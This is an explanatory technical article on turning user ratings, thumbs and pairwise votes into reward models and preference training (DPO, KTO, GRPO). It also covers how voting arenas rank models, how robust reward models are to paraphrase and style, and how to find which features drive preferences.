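Stars are also uneven steps, since the difference between 4 and 5 may be larger than that between 2 and 3. An ordinal model allows for this by giving each user a threshold c for each number of stars:

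$$P(\text{at least } k \text{ stars})=\sigma(s_y-c_{u,k})$$

If a text has a score of 1, a user whose threshold for five stars is 2 will give it five stars 27% of the time, and a user whose threshold is 0 will do so 73% of the time. A five-star scale needs four thresholds per user, which is too many to estimate from a handful of ratings. It is more realistic to use one set of thresholds for all users and estimate a single shift for each user.

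When the same person has rated several completions to one prompt, the developer can avoid the problem by turning the ratings into votes. Lambert describes a common method that pairs the highest-rated completion with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. The rater's habit of scoring high or low cancels out, but the size of the difference is lost, because 5 stars against 4 becomes the same vote as 5 against 1.

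### Thumbs

A thumb concerns one completion, so the usual tool is a classifier, a model that takes the prompt and completion and returns the probability u of a click. Most of the classifiers that Nie and colleagues trained use the loss

$$L=-\big[t\log u+(1-t)\log(1-u)\big]$$

where t is 1 if the user clicked and 0 if not. Under this definition, a reply that delighted a user who never clicks counts the same as a bad one. A developer can instead keep only the replies that received a thumb and predict whether it pointed up or down. That removes the silent users, but it leaves far fewer examples, all of them from people who click.

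Clicks are so rare that teams often rebalance the data before training. Suppose a million replies include 1,000 with a thumbs-up, or 0.1%. A team keeps all of these and a random 9,000 of the 999,000 others, which brings the share of positives to 10%. It has kept only one negative in 111, so the classifier will learn odds that are 111 times too high. The correction is

$$\text{odds in use}=\text{odds from the classifier}\times\frac{0.001/0.999}{0.1/0.9}=\frac{\text{odds from the classifier}}{111}$$

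An output of 50% means odds of 1 to 1, which become 1 to 111, or about 0.9%. An output of 90% becomes 7.5%.

The correction doesn't change the order of the replies, so a developer who only wants the best of several candidates can skip it. The developer needs it when adding the outputs of several classifiers, because an uncorrected 50% for a thumbs-up would count as much as a true 50% chance that the user continues the conversation. The correction requires that the team discarded negatives at random. If the team kept a larger share of them from coding than from role-play, each type of task needs its own divisor.

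### Training the policy without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on votes and skips the separate reward model. It relies on the result that ideal training with a KL penalty multiplies the starting probability of each completion by e^(r/β). Solving that equation for r gives the score that any policy implies:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}+\text{a term that depends only on } x$$

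As before, π is the current policy, ρ the starting model and β the weight of the penalty. Both completions in a vote answer the same prompt, so the last term cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry loss gives

$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\rho(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\rho(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

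Suppose β = 0.1, and training has made the winner 20 times as likely as it was at the start and the loser half as likely. The gap is 0.1 × ln 40, or 0.37, so the policy implies a 59% chance that users prefer the winner. The loss would be the same if the winner had become half as likely and the loser one-eightieth as likely. DPO can therefore lower the probability of both completions and shift it to texts that nobody has judged.

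Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) works with single thumbs. It takes its name from two psychologists who argued that people judge gains and losses against a reference point. For a completion that users liked, the loss is

$$L_{\text{KTO}}=1-\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}-z\right]\right)$$

and for one they disliked, the sign inside σ is reversed. The reference point z is the policy's average drift from the starting model. If β = 0.1, z = 1 and a liked completion has become 20 times as likely, the loss is 1 − σ(0.2), or 0.45. The same completion with a thumbs-down would have a loss of 0.55. Developers can give likes and dislikes different weights if one is much more common.

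KTO suits the data that products collect, but any bias in who clicks and when directly affects training, because there is no second answer to the same message to cancel it out.

A reward model has the advantage of scoring new completions throughout training, whereas DPO and KTO in their basic form train only on completions that people judged. Lambert reports that preference data works best when the completions come from the model being trained or a closely related one. Stored votes therefore become less useful as the model changes.

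Nie and colleagues offer some evidence from a real product. They used DPO on stored pairs as a small patch for urgent safety and style problems, and it worked well. For the main training, they compared two methods that generate fresh completions: online DPO, which turns the completions into pairs, and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which draws several completions for each prompt and uses all their scores. In an A/B test, which assigns users at random to different versions, a measure of how regularly people used the product was 1.52% higher with the GRPO model than with the online DPO model. Nie and colleagues think the gain came from using scores, which are finer than pairs.

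The test didn't include KTO, and it doesn't show what happens without a reward model, because both methods depended on scores for the new completions. Fresh prompts mattered at least as much as the algorithm. Training on recent conversations instead of older ones raised the same measure by 1.6% and a measure of active users' engagement by 10.6%. DPO is probably good for small repairs, where the stored pairs show exactly the fault to fix, and a reward model probably becomes more valuable as the policy moves further from the texts people judged.

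### Texts with few votes

A text with 3 likes out of 3 has a raw approval of 100%, and one with 60 out of 80 has 75%. Few people would bet on the first. Shrinkage corrects for this by adding imaginary votes at a typical rate. If k of n votes are likes, and the prior is worth m votes at a rate of p, the estimate is

$$\frac{k+mp}{n+m}$$

An output with 3 positive votes out of 3 has a raw score of 1.00, and one with 60 out of 80 has 0.75. Adding a prior worth 10 votes, half of them positive, changes the scores to 8/13, or 0.62, and 65/90, or 0.72, so the second output now ranks higher.

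The prior has to come from the product's own data, because a wrong one can misrank texts. If 70% of votes in the product are likes, the estimates become 0.77 and 0.74, and the text with three votes is ahead again. It leads whenever the typical rate is above about 66%. The prior's strength should depend on how much true approval varies between texts. A prior worth ten votes at 50% is right when the standard deviation is about 15 percentage points. If it is only 5 points, the prior should be worth about 99 votes, still at 50%, and the estimates are 0.51 and 0.61.

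Pairwise votes need the same treatment. If one text has won all three of its votes against another, its odds of winning and the best-fitting Bradley–Terry score gap are both infinite. Adding five imaginary wins and five imaginary losses brings the odds to 8 to 5 and the gap to 0.47. Developers often get a similar effect by penalizing large scores in the training loss.

With a prior of 10 votes at 50%, a text with one like scores 0.55 and a text with one dislike scores 0.45. Counting such sparse votes will hardly separate the texts, so the remaining information has to come from feedback on similar texts.

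### When only totals survive

Companies often keep counts and delete the individual records to protect privacy or save space. The counts they keep determine what they can still calculate.

| What survives | What a developer can still do | What disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Likes and votes for each text | Apply shrinkage | Whether ten likes came from ten people or one |
| Percentage of likes without the number of votes | Very little | The difference between 3 of 3 and 300 of 300 |
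| Average stars for each text | Compare texts that many people rated | Each user's scale |
| Wins and losses for each pair of texts | Fit the Bradley–Terry model in full | Which votes came from the same person |
| Total wins for each text without the opponents | Rank texts that met similar opponents | The strength of the opposition |

It is easy to overlook that a win rate leaves out which opponents a text faced. In the original example, B won 2 of 10 votes against A and 7 of 10 against C, or 45% overall. Suppose a new text D meets only C and wins 6 of 10. D's win rate is higher, at 60%, but B's score is 0.85 above C's, while D's is only 0.41 above. A count for each pair would have shown that B was stronger.

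### Voting arenas

Public voting arenas test these methods on a large scale. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes. The arena fits one score to each model rather than to each text, which largely solves the problem of sparse feedback because votes on all of a model's answers count toward the same score. But that score describes only the model's average performance on the prompts visitors happened to enter. The public data record which models were compared but not who voted, and *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) points out that one person may have cast many of the votes.

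The best-known platform is Chatbot Arena, which started in 2023 and is now called Arena. The company behind it, LMArena (2026), reported more than 5 million monthly users in January and raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion. It sells evaluations to AI laboratories whose models it ranks, including OpenAI and Google. By 21 August 2026 its text leaderboard covered 394 models and more than 7.9 million votes, according to the Iranian news report *رتبه بندی مدلهای هوش مصنوعی* (Mehr News). Other platforms include *SciArena* (2025), which covers questions about scientific literature, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown*.

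*Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) explains that Arena now fits a Bradley–Terry model, in which old and new votes count equally, and converts the result to the Elo range. People often call Arena's scores Elo ratings, after the system used in chess, but Elo gives more weight to recent games, which makes sense for players who improve. On Arena's scale, 400 points correspond to odds of about 10 to 1, so one unit of the Bradley–Terry score is about 174 points.

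The leading scores are close together. In the table for 9–15 November 2026 in IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is first with 1526 points and its Gemini 4 Argon is second with 1522. A 4-point lead means winning 50.6% of votes, with ties counted as half. Kimi K3.1 Pro is 24th with 1485, and the leader should win only 56% of votes against it.

The number of votes limits how finely an arena can rank models. For evenly matched models, the 95% margin of error in points is roughly 680 divided by the square root of the number of votes. Carbon had 4,273 votes, which gives about ±10, the margin in the table. Argon's margin was ±9 with 4,892 votes in October (IT之家, *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜*, 2026) and ±5 with 20,779 votes a month later. Each model would need about 58,000 votes to establish a 4-point difference between two models.

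#### Adjusting for style and for the prompt

Visitors may vote for longer or more heavily formatted answers whatever their content. Arena's style control adds the differences in length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$\log\text{-odds}=s_i-s_j+\gamma\cdot(\text{style}_i-\text{style}_j)$$

The fit estimates γ, the effect of style, along with the scores. Suppose a model wins 60% of its votes against a rival, a score gap of 0.41, and its longer answers account for 0.20 of that. The adjusted gap is 0.21, and the model would win about 55% of votes if the answers were equally long. But users sometimes want the extra detail, and then the adjustment lowers the model's score for something they value.

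An average score can also hide large differences between tasks. Only 0.6% of the prompts on Arena concern SQL, a language for querying databases. Frick and colleagues estimate that a stable ranking takes 3,000 to 5,000 votes, so a separate SQL ranking would require around a million votes across all prompts. Their alternative, Prompt-to-Leaderboard, trains a language model to read a prompt and return a Bradley–Terry score for each competing model on that prompt. They trained it on up to 1.5 million votes covering 130 models. It predicted votes on new prompts much better than the general leaderboard, and averaging its predictions over 100 to 250 prompts gave a ranking close to the one for a whole category such as mathematics.

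A router then used the predictions to send each prompt to the model with the highest expected score. In January 2025 the best version of this router scored 1389 on Arena, against 1364 for the strongest single model it could choose, which amounts to winning 53.6% of votes between the two. The router's lead was 51 points when each system was judged by its worst category. Four routers shared 8,616 votes, so each score was uncertain by about 15 points, and the result doesn't show which size of router was best. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who co-wrote the paper, also runs LMArena, but the largest router also beat every model it could choose from on LiveBench, a separate benchmark with checkable answers.

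#### Where one score per model fails

Bakshi and colleagues tested the assumption that gaps add up on 1.8 million Arena votes from 2023 and 2024, and found that it fails for closely related models. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their 7,797 decisive votes, but the models' results against other opponents implied 60.3%. Between versions of the same model, the log-odds of a win were 1.37 times as large as predicted, so a predicted win rate of 70% would really be 76%.

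According to Bakshi and colleagues, the better of two similar answers wins more reliably because the answers differ in only a few details. This had little effect on the order of the leaderboard. It is a bigger problem for a company comparing a new version of its model with the old one, because a general score will understate the difference. Reward models may have the same problem, since they often compare two completions from one policy, but Bakshi and colleagues present this only as a hypothesis.

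#### How few votes can change the top rank

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked how many votes they would have to remove to change which model ranked first. They estimated each vote's influence, removed the most influential votes, and refitted the scores to confirm the change.

| Arena | Who judged | Votes removed | Share of all votes |
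|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

In the most extreme case, the top two models were versions of GPT-4, and in the two votes, the second-placed version lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets have a large influence because, if a model has a 95% chance of winning, one loss lowers its score as much as 19 wins raise it.

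The result is less alarming than it sounds, because Huang and colleagues searched for the votes whose removal would most change the ranking. Removing two votes at random would almost never change the order. In basketball data, removing 17 of 109,892 games was also enough to change the top team. The test does show that the two leading models were practically tied, so ranking one alone in first place was misleading. MT-bench rankings were more robust, perhaps because experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions. The study's data are also much smaller than Arena's present collection, although a new model still enters with only a few thousand votes.

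Deliberate manipulation is a more serious concern. Huang and colleagues cite research in which planting a few hundred votes among 1.7 million changed the top ranks.

#### Choosing which results to publish

A company can also improve its score by testing several versions of a model privately and publishing only the best. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Arena let some companies do this, and they identified 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release.

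Even if all 27 had been equally good, the highest score would on average have been about 20 points too high, given a margin of error of ±20 points, or a standard error of about 10, for each score. Singh and colleagues showed the role of luck by submitting two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

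The effect of luck on the published model's score should shrink as it collects more votes. The advantage gained by choosing the version that best suits Arena's visitors will last, but it may not carry over to other users. Meta acknowledged that it had entered a version of Llama 4 optimised for Arena, and the ordinary version did much worse, according to The Decoder's *Popular AI benchmark LMArena allegedly favors large providers, study claims*.

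Companies whose models appear more often also receive more prompts and votes to train on. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 30%. In their experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% increased its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a test drawn from Arena prompts, but had limited benefits on other tasks.

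LMArena disputes the study's claims. Most of the study's lead researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this. But publishing only the best of several scores creates a mathematical bias whoever does it, and more votes for the other models will not remove it. Singh and colleagues propose that LMArena permanently publish every score, including those from private tests, and limit how many versions a company can test at once.

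## Scoring texts that nobody has rated

A reward model scores texts that nobody has judged by representing each one as an *embedding*, a list of numbers, and computing the score from those numbers. Texts that the model treats as similar have similar embeddings, so one vote between two texts also changes the scores of many others. Some of those changes will be wrong if the embedding leaves out something that matters, or if the two texts differed in several ways.

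### How one vote spreads

In the simplest reward model, the score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding:

$$r(x,y)=w\cdot\phi(x,y)=w_1\phi_1+w_2\phi_2+\dots$$

Here φ(x,y) is the embedding of completion y to prompt x, and w is a list of weights, one for each number in the embedding. Most reward models end in a layer of this kind. Suppose for now that training changes only the weights, not the embedding.

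When y⁺ beats y⁻, the Bradley–Terry loss pushes their scores apart with a force of 1 − p, where p is the chance the model gave y⁺. One training step moves the weights along the difference between the two embeddings:

$$w_{\text{new}}=w+\eta(1-p)\,\big[\phi(x,y^+)-\phi(x,y^-)\big]$$

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. To find the effect on a third text z, we multiply its embedding by the change in the weights:

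$$\Delta r(z)=\eta(1-p)\;\phi(z)\cdot\big[\phi(x,y^+)-\phi(x,y^-)\big]$$

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula. The dot product multiplies two lists number by number and adds up the results. The score of text z therefore rises in proportion to how far its embedding points in the direction from the loser's embedding to the winner's. If it points the opposite way, the score falls, and if it lies at right angles, the score stays the same. The score can change even if z is about another topic and shares no words with either completion.

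Suppose the embedding has only two numbers, which record whether an answer is friendly and whether it is correct. Both weights start at 0, and η is 1. In the first vote, a friendly, correct answer beats one that is neither. In the second, both answers are friendly and the correct one wins.

| Answer | Embedding | Score after first vote | Score after second vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly and correct | (1, 1) | 1.00 | 1.38 |
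| Friendly but wrong | (1, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cold but correct | (0, 1) | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Cold and wrong | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The first vote raises both weights to 0.5, so a friendly but wrong answer gains as much as a correct but cold one. A thousand more votes of the same kind would raise the weights further but keep them equal. The second pair separates them because its difference is (0, 1), which changes only the weight on correctness. The model already gave the correct answer a 62% chance of being preferred, so that weight rises by 0.38.

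The equal split in the first vote depends on how the embedding scales its features. If it recorded friendliness as 2 instead of 1, the same vote would give weights of 1 for friendliness and 0.5 for correctness. The friendly but wrong answer would then gain 2.0 and the cold but correct one 0.5. Doubling a feature's size quadruples its effect, even though the vote hasn't changed, because the size raises the weight and is then multiplied by that weight in the score.

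With thousands of numbers in a real embedding, almost every vote is ambiguous in this way. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, give the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. People assume she liked the small classes, not that she chose Brown because it comes first alphabetically. The standard model doesn't use this kind of background knowledge. Their method has a language model write reasons for choosing each option, condenses the reasons into 10 or 15 named dimensions, and fits weights only to those. It improved predictions of new choices in experiments with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 people choosing films. They didn't run the experiment on language model replies, where the named dimensions captured only 6% of the variation between options, compared with 14–17% for dilemmas, films and wines.

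The derivation also shows that a feature's weight can't be learned from pairs that never differ in that feature. If both answers in every pair are equally friendly, the difference in friendliness is always 0, and no vote will change its weight. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) found that two datasets differed greatly in which features varied within pairs, even though their annotators had received the same instructions. PRISM's replies came from 21 models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment's came from one model prompted to give four replies expressing diverse values, so its pairs differed more in content, such as whether they recommended luxury or budget options. A developer can check which features vary before paying for any votes, and choose pairs accordingly.

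### Neighbours, kernels and trained networks

A linear score keeps rising as a feature grows. After the two votes above, a gushing, wrong answer with a friendliness of 5 would score 2.5, even though nobody has judged an answer like it. The friendly, correct answer scores only 1.38.

A nearest-neighbour method avoids this by giving a new text the average preference signal of the few judged texts closest to it. If the three closest received +1, +1 and −1, the new text gets 0.33. Because the score is an average, it can't be higher than the score of the best judged text.

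Kernel methods make the influence of a judged text fade smoothly with distance. A common choice for the similarity of two texts at distance d is

$$k=e^{-d^2/2\ell^2}$$

where ℓ sets how far the influence reaches. One vote then changes the score of text z by

$$\Delta r(z)=\eta(1-p)\,\big[k(z,y^+)-k(z,y^-)\big]$$

With ℓ = 1, the first vote in the example raises the winner's score by 0.32, lowers the loser's by the same amount, and changes the gushing answer's by about 0.0001. The friendly but wrong answer and the cold but correct one are each as far from the winner as from the loser, so their scores don't change and they remain tied. The kernel limits extrapolation to texts far from the rated ones, but it doesn't identify which feature led to the vote.

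They also need judged texts near the one being scored. If ℓ is too small, a vote affects only near-copies, and if it is very large, the method behaves much like a linear one. In an embedding of 4,096 numbers, nearly all pairs of random points on a sphere of radius 1 are about 1.41 apart, so a point's nearest neighbor is barely closer than the other points. Real embeddings form clusters, which reduces the problem.

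Fine-tuning changes a network's embedding as well as the weights on it. For a small step, the formula for Δr still holds if we replace each text's embedding with a list of how strongly its score responds to each of the network's internal weights. This list changes during training, so the network can amplify a feature that starts out weak. Suppose correctness registers as 0.1 instead of 1. With a fixed embedding and weights of 0, a vote between two answers that differ only in correctness separates their scores by 0.005. If training has amplified the feature to 1, the same vote separates them by 0.5.

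Movva and colleagues' results give a rough idea of the benefit. They measured prediction by AUC, here the chance that a model ranks a random pair whose first reply won above a random pair whose first reply lost. Random guessing gives 0.5. A fine-tuned reward model averaged 0.766, and a simple model on fixed text embeddings about 0.70. The two used different language models, so some of the difference may come from the choice of embedding. Razin and colleagues also cite research in which reward models with fixed embeddings were competitive.

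Any model that scores texts from their embeddings alone must give identical scores to two texts with identical embeddings. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, add that a richer embedding has a drawback, because it also exposes disagreements between voters that no single score can fit. In their experiments on preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, an embedding of intermediate size often fitted best. Limited data or imperfect training is probably the reason, since in principle a richer embedding can reproduce every score a coarser one allows.

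### When the same meaning gets different scores

A paraphrase ought to score about the same as the original. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, took pairs from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, and altered them in 28 ways that should leave the better answer better. They tested ten reward models. The results for one of them, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, show the range:

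| Change to the texts | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Spaces around punctuation | 92% | 91% |
| Random typos | 91% | 85% |
| Paraphrase | 91% | 75% |
| Letters replaced by identical-looking ones | 90% | 59% |
| Answer formats swapped in maths problems | 95% | 73% |
| Comment "bad" after each line of the right code, "good" after each line of the wrong code | 93% | 22% |

Paraphrasing typically lowered the models' scores by 8 to 16 points. Even a critic model with 70 billion parameters fell from 92% to 82%. The model that scored highest before a change lost its lead after 18 of the 28 changes, so a developer who picks a reward model by its benchmark score may not get the most reliable one.

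The maths result is an example of the friendly-or-correct problem in a real dataset. Every correct maths answer in RewardBench appeared in a LaTeX box, and every wrong one followed the heading "# Answer". A reward model could therefore do well by recognising the box. When Wu and colleagues swapped the formats, some models scored much lower, though one with 20 billion parameters rose from 94% to 95%.

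Some of the paraphrase loss may come from the paraphrases themselves rather than the reward models. A language model wrote them, and Wu and colleagues checked their meaning only on a small scale. A poor paraphrase can also remove whatever made the winner better. The identical-looking letters are clearer evidence, since a human reader would notice no change.

Later tests give conflicting results on how serious the problem is. *Reward Auditor* (2025) found that changes to the reply's style caused more frequent and larger failures than changes to the prompt, and suggests that some models rely on matching words. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) used a language model to reword every reply and found that the reward models' preferences persisted. The losing replies in that benchmark violated criteria specific to the user, and such violations may be easier to recognise however the reply is worded.

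#### Training on paraphrases

One remedy is to penalise a reward model for scoring paraphrases differently. Wu and colleagues trained on texts with known scores s and added a second term to the loss:

$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2+\alpha\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2$$

where ỹ is a paraphrase of y. If a text with a true score of 3 gets 3.0 and its paraphrase gets 2.5, the first term is 0 and the second, with their α of 10, is 2.5.

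On ordinary chat, this cut the average drop in accuracy across all the changes from 15.3 to 7.9 points. Accuracy on the altered texts rose from 78.3% to 82.6%, but accuracy on the originals fell from 93.6% to 90.5%. On safety questions, the method reduced accuracy on both altered and original texts. Oddly, it made hardly any difference to paraphrases in the harder chat questions or in reasoning, where most of the gain came from other kinds of changes.

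#### Why DPO is more sensitive to wording

The score that DPO implies comes from the probabilities of a text's tokens, so a vote affects the scores of other texts differently. If each reply is one token and the embedding is fixed, a vote for "Yes" over "No" changes only the parameters for those two tokens. "Sure" and "Nope" keep their relative probabilities, so DPO learns nothing about which of them is better. With longer replies the effect can be worse, and making "Yes" more likely can make "Sure" less likely, because tokens that suit the same position compete for probability.

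Razin and colleagues tested this with four handwritten replies that expressed agreement and four that expressed disagreement. They trained both kinds of model to prefer agreement, and both ranked the original replies perfectly. On paraphrases, the separate reward models were 100% correct, while the DPO-style scores were correct only about 2% of the time. Training on only eight replies exaggerates the effect. With a large preference dataset and six language models, the separate reward models also lost some accuracy on paraphrases, but they were generally more accurate than the DPO-style scores.

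### When similar texts differ in one decisive fact

The opposite error is to give two texts nearly the same score when one contains a serious mistake. "Take the tablets with food" and "take the tablets without food" share most of their words, and an embedding may place them close together. Votes on other texts then move both scores by almost the same amount.

RewardBench includes a set of chat questions whose replies differ subtly. The standard reward model that Wu and colleagues trained chose the better reply in 93.6% of ordinary chat pairs but in only 70.6% of these subtler pairs. Movva and colleagues excluded questions with objectively correct answers, partly because text embeddings are unlikely to encode correctness.

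A network can learn such distinctions when its training pairs isolate them. Razin and colleagues gave a 1-billion-parameter model a graph and two orderings of its points, only one of which formed a Hamiltonian cycle, a round trip that visits every point once. The answers looked alike because they listed the same points. After training on such pairs, the reward model identified the valid cycle in 98% of new cases. The DPO-style score reached 99.3%, although the same model couldn't generate a single valid cycle. Real feedback rarely contains pairs this clean, because two chatbot completions usually differ in many ways besides the one that matters.

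Benchmark designers create clean pairs by planting errors. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) contains 7,200 pairs of long replies in which one reply has a false statement or harmful passage inserted at a random position. The other has a harmless passage inserted at the same position, so a reward model can't identify the bad reply by detecting the insertion alone. RM-Bench, which *RightDiff* (2026) uses for evaluation, combines planted errors with differences in polish, so a reward model does well only if it scores substance above style.

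Planted errors may be too easy to detect, however. For its factuality test, *RewardBench 2* (2025) compared false replies that a model produced naturally with false replies from a model told to make subtle mistakes. The natural errors were harder for reward models to detect. A good result on planted errors therefore overstates how well a reward model will catch the mistakes a policy actually makes.

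### Finding out what a reward model has learned

Length and formatting are the best-known shortcuts. Lambert suggests in *Beyond "Just Style"* that longer answers feel more thorough or trustworthy to people who judge them quickly. He compares a model's answers to the same question before and after preference training. The later answer gives similar information with more headings, lists and words. WildBench and AlpacaEval, another automatic test of chatbots, now correct their scores for length.

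A developer can check for this shortcut by measuring accuracy separately on the test pairs where the longer reply won and those where the shorter one did. Suppose the longer reply won in 60% of the pairs, and a reward model is right on 90% of those and 40% of the others. Its overall accuracy is 70%, but it does worse than a coin toss when people preferred the shorter reply.

A reward model's reliance on style will also show up when users ask for different styles. *RMGAP* (2026) takes four replies in different styles and writes prompts to suit each one. A terse definition of armed robbery should score highest when the user wants a precise legal definition, and a chatty one when the user is preparing a safety workshop for teenagers. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a recent reward model, averaged 70% on this test, and an older model from the same family averaged 65%.

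#### Changing one thing at a time

Editing a single feature gives more direct evidence. *DynaCF* (2026) rewrites the winning reply to neutralise its formatting, verbosity or tone while keeping its content, and leaves the losing reply unchanged. It then compares the margin between the two replies' scores before and after the rewrite. If the winner scores 2.0 and the loser 1.2, the margin is 0.8. If removing the winner's bullet points lowers its score to 1.0, the margin becomes −0.2, so the bullet points added a full point and decided the outcome.

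This test should be paired with one that keeps the style the same and changes the content. If a reward model gave every text the same score, adding bullet points would not change the score, but neither would introducing a false date. A good reward model's scores should change little in the first test and a lot in the second.

#### Extracting readable features from votes

Both tests require the developer to suspect a particular feature in advance. Movva and colleagues developed a method that finds candidates automatically. They compute an embedding of each reply in a pair and subtract one from the other. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that has to reconstruct each difference from a few active features. With the settings they used, 32 features are available and about four are active for a typical pair. A language model looks at pairs where a feature is strong and describes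 it in words, and another checks whether the description fits new pairs. Finally, they estimate how each feature affects the vote while holding length constant:

$$P(A \text{ wins})=\sigma(a+b\,z+c\,\Delta\text{words})$$

Here z is the strength of the feature in reply A relative to reply B, Δwords is the difference in word count, and a, b and c are fitted parameters. A positive b means people tended to choose replies with the feature.

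| Dataset | Feature of the reply | Change in win rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF, an early collection of votes on helpfulness and harmlessness | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

The last figure shows why a developer should read the examples behind a feature. Three quarters of the Community Alignment annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation. Sustainability was irrelevant to the questions. But a reward model could learn to penalise the subject itself, even when someone asks about recycling.

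The refusals in Arena were often correct, as the other reply contained unsafe material. A reward model trained on Arena votes was right on only 8.9% of safety questions in RewardBench 2, compared with 25% for random guessing. Movva and colleagues then reversed the votes on the 1,000 pairs where the feature was strongest, and safety accuracy rose to 46.2% with no clear loss elsewhere. This is good evidence that the feature influenced the reward model. For most other features, they have only a correlation with votes.

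The 32 features recovered 67% of the fine-tuned reward model's improvement over guessing when predicting votes. In a sample of pairs where annotators had explained their choices, at least one active feature matched the explanation 60% of the time, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) presents an earlier method, which compresses preference data into written principles. In Movva and colleagues' own comparison, their method found over 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences, including the aversion to refusals, which the earlier method missed.

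All of this describes the votes, but a reward model may have learned something else from them. Two other methods look for readable features inside the language model that does the scoring. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) found one feature for structured mathematical or programming content and another for ethical considerations such as privacy. *SparseRM* (2025) examined preferences for truthful answers. Four of the ten most prominent features concerned whether a statement was correct, with labels such as "WRONG, untrue remarks". So a language model's internal embedding can contain information about truth that a general-purpose text embedding probably lacks. Another of the ten features was about jokes and pranks, and a reward that depends on it could lower the score of a true answer because it is funny.

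### New topics, languages and policies

Wu and colleagues trained their standard reward model on open-ended conversations, with no explicit coding, arithmetic or safety examples. It still chose the better answer in 86.6% of reasoning pairs and 84.6% of safety pairs. The reasoning figure overstates the model's ability, because the format of the maths pairs gave away the better answer, as described above. Accuracy on reasoning averaged 65.9% across all the changes to wording and format.

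Preferences also change with the setting. Movva and colleagues found that flippant jokes made a reply more likely to be preferred on Reddit and Arena but less likely in HH-RLHF. A reward model trained on one of these sources will apply that source's preference about jokes to text from the others, and if the sources are mixed, the opposing preferences may cancel out.

Razin and colleagues trained reward models on a large set of preferences, then tested them on replies translated into French and Spanish. They grouped these results with those for paraphrases, since translation also keeps the meaning and changes the tokens. Reward models with a separate score again held up better than DPO-style ones. When the subject changed from general chat to maths and code, the DPO-style models did as well or better. A developer with users in several languages therefore has a reason to prefer a separate reward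 model, though testing on translated replies doesn't show whether French or Spanish speakers want the same things as English speakers.

A newer policy writes texts unlike those that users judged. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that a reward model fitted to the starting policy's texts becomes unreliable as the policy changes, even with unlimited votes. The paper's method retrains the reward model at intervals and gives more weight to votes on texts that the current policy is more likely to write. This improved results in summarisation and chat, but reweighting can't supply votes on texts that the starting policy never wrote. The method also requires knowing how likely the starting policy was to write each text in the data.

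*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports a case where a reward did transfer. It adjusted an LLM judge's probabilities using answers from four other models, then kept the resulting reward fixed while training a fifth model for 100 steps. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout, so the policy did not learn to inflate its reward. The policy was small, with 1.7 billion parameters, and the tasks had an answer key. When quality is a matter of taste, there is no answer key to compare the reward against, so the only check is to collect new votes on the new policy's texts.

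## Choosing which completions to ask users about

New votes are scarce, so developers have to choose which completions to ask users about. A policy can generate many completions for a prompt, but a user will rarely compare more than two. Sixteen completions form 120 pairs. If 14 of the 16 are near-copies of each other, 91 of those pairs contain two near-copies, and a developer who picks pairs at random will use about three-quarters of the votes on texts that hardly differ. That still leaves plenty of other comparisons if there are a million votes, but fewer than 500 if there are 2,000.

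Active learning is meant to avoid this waste by having a program select the examples that people label. Here, the examples are pairs of completions that people vote on.

### When a prediction of 50% is worth testing

A reward model may predict a 50% chance that users prefer one text to another because its training data contain either good evidence that the two are equal or no relevant evidence. A single score per text can't distinguish these cases. Developers therefore train an ensemble, a group of models that all fit the votes so far but may make different predictions about other texts. To save computing power, the models often share one large network and differ only in their final layers, called heads.

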